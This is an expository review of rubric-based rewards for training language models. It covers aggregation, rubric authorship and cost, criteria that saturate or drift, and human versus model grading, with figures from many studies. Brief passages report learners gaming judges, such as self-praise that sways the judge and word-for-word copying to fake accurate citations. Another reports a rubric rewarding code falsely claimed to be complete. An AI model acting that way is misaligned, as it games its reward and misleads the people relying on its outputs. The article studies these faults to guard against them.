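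Explicit aggregation shows where every point came from, but it requires about 120 verdicts for a group of 16 answers, compared with 16 marks for implicit aggregation. With implicit aggregation, the judge can treat an overdose as disqualifying without a written gate, but it can also ignore a criterion, which wouldn't be visible from the mark alone.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. In the conference version, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the best rubric method beat the direct score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would take a score of 20 to about 26. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The generic rubric did worse than the rubrics written for each question. The researchers attribute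 this to the generic rubric leaving out the requirements and common mistakes of particular questions.

The HealthBench result needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. Both also used rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence, since those questions have answer keys.

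The advantage over a judge with a reference answer was much smaller. The 2025 preprint describes it as small but consistent in the main experiments. It gives exact figures for a further experiment, in which the researchers trained the learner on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
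| Score with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric generated from a reference | 35.9% |

The best rubric method gained 12 points over the direct score. Giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric gained 7.8 points, and rubrics generated without a reference did almost exactly as well. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference or a rubric. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, close to those generated from a reference.

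Gunjal and colleagues also did runs with parts of the rubric removed. With only the essential criteria, the learner scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, so the less important criteria did help. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. They suggest this is because it's hard for a model to predict which mistakes a learner will make. Without the importance labels, the learner scored 38.8%. The increase could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the labels helped.

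Rubrics also helped weaker judges. In a separate comparison, a learner trained with a seven-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it scored answers directly. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%, and with a 14-billion-parameter judge they were almost equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%. In another test, judges scored about 3,000 pairs of medical answers, each pairing an answer approved by clinicians with a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size gave the better answer the higher score more often when they had a rubric, and the smaller ones improved most. A rubric can supply facts that a small judge may not know, such as the right starting dose of bicarbonate, so that the judge only has to check whether the answer says "150".

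### Giving credit for a different path

That check has the same weakness as comparing answers with a reference. The figure of "about 150 milliequivalents" comes from one reference answer, so an equally careful answer that started with a somewhat different dose would fail an essential criterion.

Better wording solves part of the problem. In a legal case where either conclusion is defensible, the criterion "Concludes that the contract is valid" rejects good answers that conclude the opposite. Changing it to "Reaches a conclusion on whether the contract is valid and supports it with the statute and the facts" allows good arguments for either side to receive credit. Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument when a dispute affects only the result or the reasons for it.

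Scoring is harder when one conclusion makes a later step irrelevant. Suppose step A asks whether the contract is valid and is worth four points, and step B asks what damages are due under it and is worth six. A candidate who defensibly argues that the contract is invalid has no reason to discuss damages under it. Nagl considers two ways of calculating the total, and both are unfair. If the total stays at ten, a perfect answer that finds the contract invalid gets only four out of ten. If the total drops to four, the candidate gets full marks for less work than a candidate who had to answer both steps.

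In training, either choice would bias the learner's legal conclusions. Suppose the learner argues step A well whichever side it takes and usually earns four of the six points on step B.

| Learner's conclusion on A | Score with a total of ten | Score when B is dropped from the total |
|---|---|---|
| The contract is valid | 8/10 = 0.8 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| The contract is invalid | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/4 = 1.0 |

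Training pushes the learner towards finding contracts valid with a fixed total and invalid with the reduced total, regardless of which argument is better.

A fairer rubric has a separate path for each defensible conclusion, with a comparable chance to earn points on each. For example, the path on which the contract is invalid could give more points for a fuller treatment of the objections. According to Nagl, the examiner must decide how the totals compare, because no formula can determine how much work on one path equals a given amount on another. Another solution is to change the task, as German exams sometimes do by requiring an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*). The candidate then discusses step B even after answering no to step A, so everyone can earn all ten points.

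The judge also has to record why a step is missing. A missing damages step is "not applicable" if the candidate defensibly found the contract invalid, "not met" if the candidate forgot about damages, and a follow-on error if the candidate wrongly found the contract invalid. An answer may also contradict itself by finding the contract invalid in one paragraph and valid in the next. Nagl warns that the judge must not then choose whichever path gives the most points, which would reward the candidate for arguing both ways.

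Some good solutions will fit none of the rubric's paths. Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for merits the rubric doesn't list, such as a sound solution nobody expected, if the marker gives a written reason. Unforeseen paths should otherwise go to the examiner, which is practical for an exam but not for millions of training answers. Nagl found no study testing automatic graders of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors, so we don't know how well they would apply such a rubric.

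### Ties among the best answers

A rubric of yes-or-no criteria gives a score of 1 to every answer that meets them all, even if one answer is excellent and another merely good. If all 16 answers in a group score 1, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why scoring mistakes at the top of the scale matter most. They use the formula behind DPO, under which training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is a constant. Suppose an excellent answer starts with a probability of 1% and a good one with 10%. If both score 1, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the good answer remains ten times as likely as the excellent one.

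The exponential also concentrates training on the answers with the highest scores. Suppose the scores of the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Zhang and colleagues assume. The share of the trained learner's answers that come from the top tenth is then

(e^(1/β) − e^(0.9/β)) / (e^(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the top 10% of the original model's answers supply 63% of the trained model's answers. The bottom half supplies less than 1%, so a judge who ranks those answers in the wrong order does little harm. Zhang and colleagues calculated what would happen if a reward reversed the order of the best answers. The model would improve at first, but its quality would collapse as training moved it further from the original. A reward that ranked only the top 10% correctly would come close to the best possible result after a moderate amount of training.

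To test this, they had GPT-4.1 write rubrics, then refine them by turning differences between two strong answers into criteria. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model of the same size.

| Training method | Wins on health questions | Wins on finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong answers | 25.8% | 26.0% |
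| Original rubric | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The pairs from the weaker model added little, as the theory predicts, because they mostly show the difference between mediocre and decent answers. On health questions, the original rubric did worse than plain imitation. GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, so the trained model may partly have learned to match its preferences. But the score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, rose too, from 0.30 to 0.35.

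Finer scales are another way to break ties. A judge could rate the explanation from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no, but would be less consistent. Adding criteria keeps the verdicts simple, although answers can still tie at the new maximum score.

### What a fixed list has to miss

A mathematical result suggests that adding criteria can never completely solve the problem. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that for any finite set of criteria there is some true standard of quality that the set misses entirely. However the developer weights the criteria, the total has no correlation with that standard. In symbols, for criteria c₁ to cₙ there is a standard R with

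min E[(R − Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ − β)²] = Var(R)

where E is the average over questions and answers, and the minimum is over all weights αᵢ and constants β (a different β from the drift penalty). Var(R), the variance of R, is the error from guessing the average quality every time. The best possible weighting does no better than that.

For example, suppose a legal adviser should give a firm verdict when the facts settle the matter and a cautious one when they don't. The rubric has two criteria, and the four possible cases are equally common.

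| Gives a firm verdict | The facts settle the matter | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

Half of the firm verdicts are good, and so are half of the cautious ones. The advice is also good half the time whether or not the facts settle the matter. So neither criterion correlates with good advice, nor does any weighted sum of the two.

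Gupta and colleagues use geometry to prove the general case. They subtract each criterion's average and treat the criteria as directions in a space whose points are all the possible ways of scoring questions and answers. The weighted sums of n criteria fill at most n dimensions of this space. If the space has more than n dimensions, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and a standard that points in that direction is uncorrelated with any of them.

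The result applies only to weighted sums. A judge who reads both criteria in the table and considers how they fit together could recognise good advice every time. Adding a third criterion, "Is firm only when the facts settle the matter, and cautious otherwise", would also fix the example. The proof shows that the weighted sum would still miss another standard if there were enough different cases, but not that anyone would care about that standard, which might reward some answers and punish others for no reason. The proof also relies on choosing the standard after the criteria are fixed, whereas a sensible developer chooses criteria with a standard already in mind.

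Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for each question, though they say it isn't meant to refute the practical success of fixed criteria. The theorem also applies to these question-specific criteria, because the same geometry applies to the many possible answers to a single question. They have a practical advantage because their writer knows the question. For example, a criterion about factual consistency suits a history question but may be harmful for a short story.

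The evidence for this advantage is reasonable but uneven. The generic rubric's poor results in *Rubrics as Rewards* support it. Gupta and colleagues had model judges write criteria for each question before choosing between two answers, and compared them with judges following a standard instruction. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.4% when it wrote criteria first, but the older GPT-4's fell from 79.9% to 78.0%.

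## Who writes the criteria, and when they should change

A rubric for the question about the Roman Republic could come from a historian, from a language model that has read a historian's answer, or from a model that has only the question. The historian knows which mistakes matter. A model with a reference answer can turn the facts in that answer into criteria, along with any errors it contains. A model with only the question must rely on its own knowledge, which may be no better than the learner's. Chen and colleagues also describe arrangements in which people and models share the work.

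In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model generated from a reference answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written rubrics with rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini alone. The human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with the human rubrics had a win rate of 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for the model trained with o3-mini's.

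### What expert criteria cost

For *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 39 legal experts prepared 850 Chinese legal tasks with about 12,500 criteria. Writing each task and its rubric took about three hours and cost over 100 yuan. For *LexRubric* (2026), another legal benchmark, three paid experts worked in turn on each of 872 tasks. The reference answers and rubrics together cost about $154,000, or $177 per task.

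Training needs many more questions than a benchmark. Writing rubrics for the roughly 20,000 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used would take 60,000 expert hours at three hours each, or about 30 working years. This still takes less expert time than marking by hand, because a judge can apply the same rubric to any number of answers. But the expert has to come back whenever the rubric needs to change.

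### Judges with and without human criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a judge does when it writes its own criteria. They selected 1,147 hard-to-judge pairs of answers from existing collections of preferences. In some, the instruction had several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. The rest required the judge to find faults in the reasoning.

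Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. The researchers asked the same judges to choose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the combined human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
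| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had picked pairs in which appearances mislead. This selection probably also makes the gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns larger than it would be on ordinary pairs.

One instruction asked for Java code that converts SQL database queries to another system's format and is able "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required an answer to admit this and state which cases it covered. The model's rubric required the code to handle every case and to use particular libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured code that was falsely claimed to handle everything over an honest partial solution.

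Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Human-written criteria were far more efficient. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two per question and 85.3% with eight.

The gap was largest on safety questions. When Gemini-3-Flash used rubrics it had written itself, it chose the better answer only 25% to 29% of the time, compared with about 90% when it used human rubrics. The human rubrics specified when an answer should refuse a request, and the model's own rubrics often didn't. Only about 80 of the pairs concern safety, but a difference of 60 points is too large to be due to chance.

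Even with human rubrics, the best judges reached only about 85%. People can reasonably disagree about some of the pairs, and judges don't always follow the criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. A rule rejecting any answer that fails an essential criterion would have prevented this, since the judge had noticed the failure.

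### Learning criteria from close calls

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) argues that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general. Most decent answers are clear and fairly complete, so criteria about clarity and completeness rarely show which of two close answers is better. The paper's method instead learns criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one.

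A model proposes criteria that distinguish the two answers in each pair. These go into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network learns which criteria suit each question, and each criterion also gets a weight. The program finds pairs that the weighted criteria still rank wrongly or only narrowly rank correctly. For these pairs, a model writes further answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that mark them down. The program discards criteria that are redundant or rarely useful and repeats the process, for three rounds in all. The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two groups depends only on the examples nearest to it.

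To compare answers A and B to question x, the method calculates

F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

where αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to the question, wᵢ is its weight, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict. The verdict is 1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.25 for the answer the judge prefers on that criterion. Suppose two criteria apply, with relevance times weight equal to 0.6 and 0.4. Only A meets the first and the judge prefers it, so z is 1.25. Both meet the second but B does so slightly better, so z is −0.25. F is then 0.75 − 0.10, or 0.65, and A wins. Training lowers ln(1 + e^−F) on pairs where A is the preferred answer, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with F as the gap in scores.

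On RubricBench, the method used the six highest-ranked criteria for each question. The judge was the same throughout, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B.

| Source of the rubric | All questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| The judge | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| People | 83.1% | 92.5% |

The overall gap to human rubrics shrank from 24.1 points to 0.3. Much of the gain came from the learned weights. When the researchers gave the selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, not far above the accuracy with the judge's own rubrics. Asking the model to describe a good answer, instead of what separates two answers, lowered accuracy to 73.5%.

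The remaining gap on safety is only about seven pairs, but the learned criteria also lowered the judge's accuracy on the safety questions of two general benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 91.4% with no rubric to 82.8% on one, and from 83.3% to 72.4% on the other. General preference data has few cases where the right response is a refusal, which may be why the bank covers them poorly.

The method also did not recover the human criteria. The two gave different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the method's bank of criteria ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten statement, because it had no criterion for whether an answer did the task. Some RubricBench pairs also came from the same collection as the training data. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but the bank may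 still reflect the preferences of that collection's annotators, an advantage the rubric writers didn't have. The researchers haven't used the method to train a learner.

### Vague questions, vague criteria

Some questions are hard for anyone to write good criteria for. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "explain machine learning", which has too many good answers for a list of specific criteria to cover. A vague criterion such as "gives an accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. Model judges agreed more often when the criteria contained the facts.

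The researchers' solution is to rewrite the question, but a careless rewrite can make things worse. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model narrowed this to the upper limit in one medical society's 2018 guideline, and the rubric required an exact figure and a citation. All four answers sampled from the learner failed all six criteria, so the learner would have received no useful feedback.

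*QUBRIC* takes answers from four strong models and extracts the points a full answer should contain. A model then builds a realistic scenario around one or two of them. The testosterone question became one about a sports doctor who finds an unusually high level in an Olympic powerlifter's blood test. The method also compares a strong model's answer with the learner's and turns what the learner missed into criteria. For the rewritten question, 10 of the 13 criteria separated the learner's four answers. The method discards questions that the learner finds too easy or too hard.

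On a set of difficult requests, training this way raised the score from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The score was 73.6 when the researchers built scenarios without the extracted points. Compliance with exact format instructions fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

However, the sports doctor's question differs from the one the user asked. Another user in *RubricBench* asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The better answer asked for the rate, and the worse one assumed 3%. If a developer replaced every such question with a fully specified one, the learner would get no practice asking for missing information.

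### How a fixed rubric goes stale

A good rubric can also stop working as the learner improves. Suppose a criterion for the Roman question requires answers to mention the civil wars. Early in training, some answers meet it and others don't. Once every answer in a group meets it, the criterion is saturated and gives the learner no training signal under GRPO. A criterion that no answer meets also gives no signal.

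New faults can also appear that no criterion covers. Rezaei and colleagues cite learners that began to praise their own answers, for example by announcing that the advice below was the most relevant, which often persuaded the judge. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write research reports and used another model to add criteria against such faults as they appeared. One fault they describe is copying text word for word from sources to make citations look accurate.

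### Adding criteria by comparing answers

Rezaei and colleagues' method, Online Rubrics Elicitation, keeps a human-written rubric and adds to it during training. For each question, it works as follows.

1. The current learner writes eight answers, and an earlier version writes another eight. The earlier version can be the model from before training or from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, one from each version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions tell it to look for what separates helpful answers from ones that game the system.
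3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the learner's answers against the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the learner.

With this method, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with the human rubric alone to 55.0%. Deriving new criteria from one answer at a time raised it only to 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to matter. Part of the gain may come from longer answers, though, because the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%.

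Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, found smaller benefits from Online Rubrics Elicitation when they tested it on three small models. Compared with a fixed rubric, it raised the average score across seven benchmarks from 59.4 to 59.5 for one model and by about 1.4 points for each of the other two. Their own method makes saturated criteria stricter and unreachable ones easier, while telling the rewriting model to preserve each criterion's purpose. It averaged 61.9 with the first model, but it also lets the learner practise with the rubric in view, so the rewriting may not account for all of the gain.

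### Replacing only what no longer helps

*RARE*, by Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), replaces criteria instead of adding them. The researchers tested it on video scripts, where many stories can satisfy the same request. The learner writes eight scripts, and a judge scores them against a short rubric. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 may replace it, with at most three replacements at a time. GPT-5.4 looks for a quality difference that the remaining criteria don't measure. The judge then scores the same eight scripts on the new criterion before the learner is updated. All other criteria and scores stay the same.

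In one example, every script included the elements requested for a ghost story. GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion about including those elements with one about whether the ending explained the earlier events. Four of the scripts show the effect of this change, assuming a maximum of two points.

| Script | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The reveal explains the earlier clues | 2 | 2 |
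| The explanation is incomplete | 2 | 1 |
| The explanation is incomplete in another way | 2 | 1 |
| The ghost is a fear of failure, and the strange events stay unexplained | 2 | 0 |

If these four were the whole group and tied on everything else, the old criterion would give each an advantage of 0, while the new one would give them about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that describe a fault to avoid with ones that describe a quality to achieve. On their twelve fixed measures, the learner averaged 71.98 with a fixed rubric, 73.96 with quality criteria and 75.80 with fault criteria. The fault criteria distinguished between scripts more often, and scripts can avoid the same fault in different ways. About a quarter of the new criteria that reappeared unchanged later in training had become saturated again, so replacement has to continue.

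GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and also scored the final test, which may make the method look better than it is. But when people compared 60 pairs of scripts, they preferred *RARE*'s in 38 and the fixed rubric's in 13, with no clear winner in the rest. On two other writing benchmarks the gains were small, for example from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

Changing criteria isn't always better than using a fixed rubric. Tian and colleagues adapted the method from *DR Tulu* to their scripts, and it scored 70.37, below the fixed rubric. The method keeps its initial criteria but ranks later ones by how much the answers' scores vary on each one, so it can drop a useful criterion because scores vary more on another.

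A learner may stop meeting a saturated criterion once it is removed, because nothing rewards it any more. A criterion that is kept starts to count again as soon as one answer fails it. Tian and colleagues found, however, that scripts mostly kept satisfying the earlier requirements. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents in which criteria that no longer help become dormant and can return if the old failure does. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of its criteria for a set of health questions during training, and suggests that criteria suited to a late stage may not help at the start.

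### Whose standard is it after the changes?

The main objection to letting models keep rewriting the criteria is that the criteria may drift away from what people wanted. These methods look for differences between answers, but a difference doesn't necessarily make one answer better than another. For example, the number of exclamation marks would separate many groups of answers very well.

A new criterion can easily reward a false statement, as an example from Rezaei and colleagues shows. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. They suggest that a new criterion could also reward adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too.

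Their mathematical argument for adding criteria has the same weakness. They show that

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇log π‖²] · ‖w_I‖₁

where g_U is the direction in which the true standard would move the learner, g_R is the direction the rubric gives, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true standard, and one that doesn't would add an error of its own.

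More specific criteria can also narrow what counts as correct. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a model's rubric for a problem about the area of a rectangle came to include the equation A = 24x − x². This makes partial credit easier to check, but a student could solve the problem another way without writing that equation.

The methods differ in how much human checking they keep.

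| Method | What models can change during training | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | They add criteria | The human-written criteria stay in the reward, and separate human rubrics test the result |
| *DR Tulu* | They add and drop later criteria but keep the initial ones | The final tests use rubrics that people wrote or verified |
| *RARE* | They replace saturated criteria | People compare 60 pairs of finished scripts |
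| *QUBRIC* | Nothing, because the rubrics are fixed beforehand | People review 100 verdicts by model judges |
| Support Vector Rubrics | Nothing so far, as nobody has trained a learner with them | The criteria come from human preferences |

Online Rubrics Elicitation has the strongest safeguard of the methods that change criteria during training. Even so, its general-purpose rubrics average about ten human criteria per question, and it adds about eight more. If the criteria had similar weights, over two fifths of the reward would come from ones that no person had written or approved. The learner's score on separate human rubrics still rose from 61.0 to 63.2, which is evidence against serious drift, although that test would miss any fault its rubrics don't cover.

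*RARE* relies more on models, since GPT-5.4 wrote both the initial rubrics and the changes. The human comparisons suggest that the scripts improved, although the five judges were computer science students, not screenwriters. None of these results rules out drift over a much longer run. A developer could limit that risk by capping the share of the reward that comes from new criteria and having an expert approve a sample of them. Approving a criterion should take much less time than writing a rubric, and an expert who knew some chemistry would have caught the mistake about limewater.

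## Expert judgement and models that stand in for it

Experts can use knowledge that the rubric leaves out. A chemist may notice that sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a doctor would object to a starting dose of 500 milliequivalents of bicarbonate whether or not a criterion mentioned the dose. Experts can also accept a sound answer that is missing from every answer key, which Nagl counts as an advantage of human marking without a rubric. But expert time is expensive, and experts who read the same answer often give it very different marks.

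### One professor and seventeen

In 1968, Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart studied 17 American law professors who had graded the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in grades due to differences between the essays that the professors agree on. For a single professor, the other 0.42 comes from the individual grader, who may be strict, tired or partial to a particular argument.

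Averaging the grades of k professors keeps the shared part and divides the individual part by k, provided their errors are independent. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average is

Rₖ = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.74/2.16, or 0.81, for three professors and 0.96 for 17, as in the study. The first few extra graders help most. A second grader raises reliability from 0.58 to 0.73, but passing 0.9 takes seven in total.

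The difference matters in training, where the ranking of the answers determines which ones become more probable. If one essay is better than another by one standard deviation of the shared part, and the graders' errors follow a bell curve, a single professor would rank the two correctly about 80% of the time and a panel of three about 92%.

A German study found similar disagreement. Clemens Hufeld (2024) had 15 or 16 correctors grade each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam in law. The correctors had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Two correctors picked at random would differ by much less, about two points if the grades followed a bell curve.

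A scheme for awarding points narrows the gap. In another German mock exam that Nagl describes, the spread was 5.25 points in a group of graders without a scheme and 2.94 in a group with one. Some disagreement remains because graders interpret the same criteria differently and vary in strictness. Exam boards therefore have graders practise on the same scripts, and include scripts with known scores to detect anyone whose standards have shifted. Two people may also grade each script independently, with a procedure for settling large differences.

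Independent grading matters because a grader who can see an earlier grade tends to move towards it. This makes the two graders appear to agree more than they really do, and the average of their grades contains less information than the average of two separate opinions would.

### What averaging leaves in

The Spearman–Brown formula counts everything the graders share as quality, including their prejudices. Nagl cites evidence that law grades rise with answer length, handwriting legibility and the amount of legal jargon. Grades in the German state exams also differ by the candidate's gender and the origin of their name, although these differences alone don't prove bias. If all 17 professors favoured long essays, their average grades would be skewed towards long essays too, and the reliability of those averages would still be 0.96.

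Averaging also hides why judges disagree, which can be worth knowing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to judge proposals for AI safety research. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause.

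| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different views of importance, practicality and novelty, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
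| Other | 19% |

Careful reading and a literature search could settle many of the disagreements in which someone misread the proposal or missed earlier work. But in the top two rows, which make up 44% of the disagreements, both researchers may have understood the proposal well. Collecting more votes in those cases would make the average opinion more stable without settling which technique will work.

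Discussion alone did not produce consensus. Researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, about what guessing would give. But among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Perhaps talking to a colleague helped researchers notice when their confidence was misplaced, though the 59% and 68% figures each come from only about 70 comparisons. Agreement reached 83% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, but fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition.

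### Reviewing work as a client or a maintainer would

Clients often judge professional work by accepting it, sending it back or preferring someone else's, rather than by giving it a mark. Some recent tests of AI models use the same kinds of decisions.

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues have professionals blindly compare pieces of work from their own field, without telling them which came from a person and which from a model. This keeps graders from rewarding or punishing a piece for who made it, although an expert may still recognize a model's style. Comparisons only rank the pieces against each other, so the winning piece may still be unusable.

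FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, or accept it into the project. This judgement covers more than a test suite can. A change may pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, or be so hard to read that nobody will want to repair it later. A maintainer might also accept a sound change that the tests reject. However, maintainers have their own habits and might disagree about whether to merge the same change.

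Neither kind of review is fast enough to score every answer during training, so the quality of the result depends on how well a reward model or model judge stands in for the experts.

### Comments instead of scores

An expert who marks an answer 3 out of 5 usually knows what is wrong with it, and a written comment records that information, which the mark alone does not. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, an early experiment with GPT-3-era models, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used only 100 written feedback comments to train a model to summarize Reddit posts.

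The InstructGPT model wrote a summary of each post, and the researchers commented on how to improve it. The model then wrote 20 revisions based on the comment. A program turned the comment and the revisions into vectors and kept the revision most similar to the comment. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the 100 revisions kept this way. They used the comments to get better training examples without having to write any by hand, and never turned the comments into rewards.

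Scheurer and colleagues pick the revision most similar to the comment because comments often describe what the improved text would say. The method should work less well for a comment such as "Don't mention the wedding", since the most similar revision could easily be one about the wedding.

People preferred the summaries from the model trained on revised summaries to the human-written ones 51% of the time. The figure was 44% for a model trained in the same way on the unrevised summaries, and 35% for InstructGPT without further training. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the seven-point advantage over the second model could be due to chance. The evidence that the comments improved the revisions is stronger. People preferred the selected revisions to the original summaries 67% of the time, and 72% of those revisions used at least one point from the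 comment, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised without seeing the comment.

The method needed a large model. On the simpler task of removing certain offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion parameters and about 1% for the smaller ones.

Recent work more often records experts' reasons as rubrics. A criterion applies to every answer to the same question, whereas a comment on one summary gives little help in marking the next. Methods that compare two answers and turn the difference into a new criterion use the same kind of observation as an expert's comment, but a model usually makes it. Experts write comments after seeing the answer, however, so they can respond to unexpected mistakes or good ideas.

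### How closely a model judge follows the experts

The most encouraging results come from narrow questions. HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used, includes 34 "consensus" criteria on which several physicians gave verdicts. Nagl reports that the agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the physicians fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. The physicians and the model were deciding only whether a reply met a given criterion, so the result does not test whether a model could have noticed a danger that the criteria left out.

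Legal studies have tested longer answers. These are some of the results that Nagl collects for which there is also a human baseline:

| Answers | Model judge compared with | Agreement of the judge | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| German case solutions (BenGER) | Average of three reviewers | Correlation 0.76 | Reliability of one reviewer 0.63 |
| US legal research | Majority of three attorneys | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | Kappa 0.64 between attorneys |
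| Chinese legal practice tasks (PLawBench) | Experts' scores | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 between one expert and the average |
| German public-law exam | Instructor | Weighted kappa 0.91 | Weighted kappa 0.91 between instructor and assistants |
| Korean bar-exam questions | Attorneys' scores | Correlation about 0.8 | Correlation 0.93, on easier questions |

(Weighted kappa counts a large difference between two grades as a worse disagreement than a small one.)

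Agreement is higher for the model than for the people in the top two rows, but the studies compared the model with a panel and the people with one another, and a panel is easier to agree with. Suppose three attorneys each give the right verdict on 90% of yes-or-no items, independently of one another. Any two of them agree 82% of the time. Their majority is right 97% of the time, so a model that was also right 90% of the time, independently of them, would agree with the majority 88% of the time and appear better than the attorneys.

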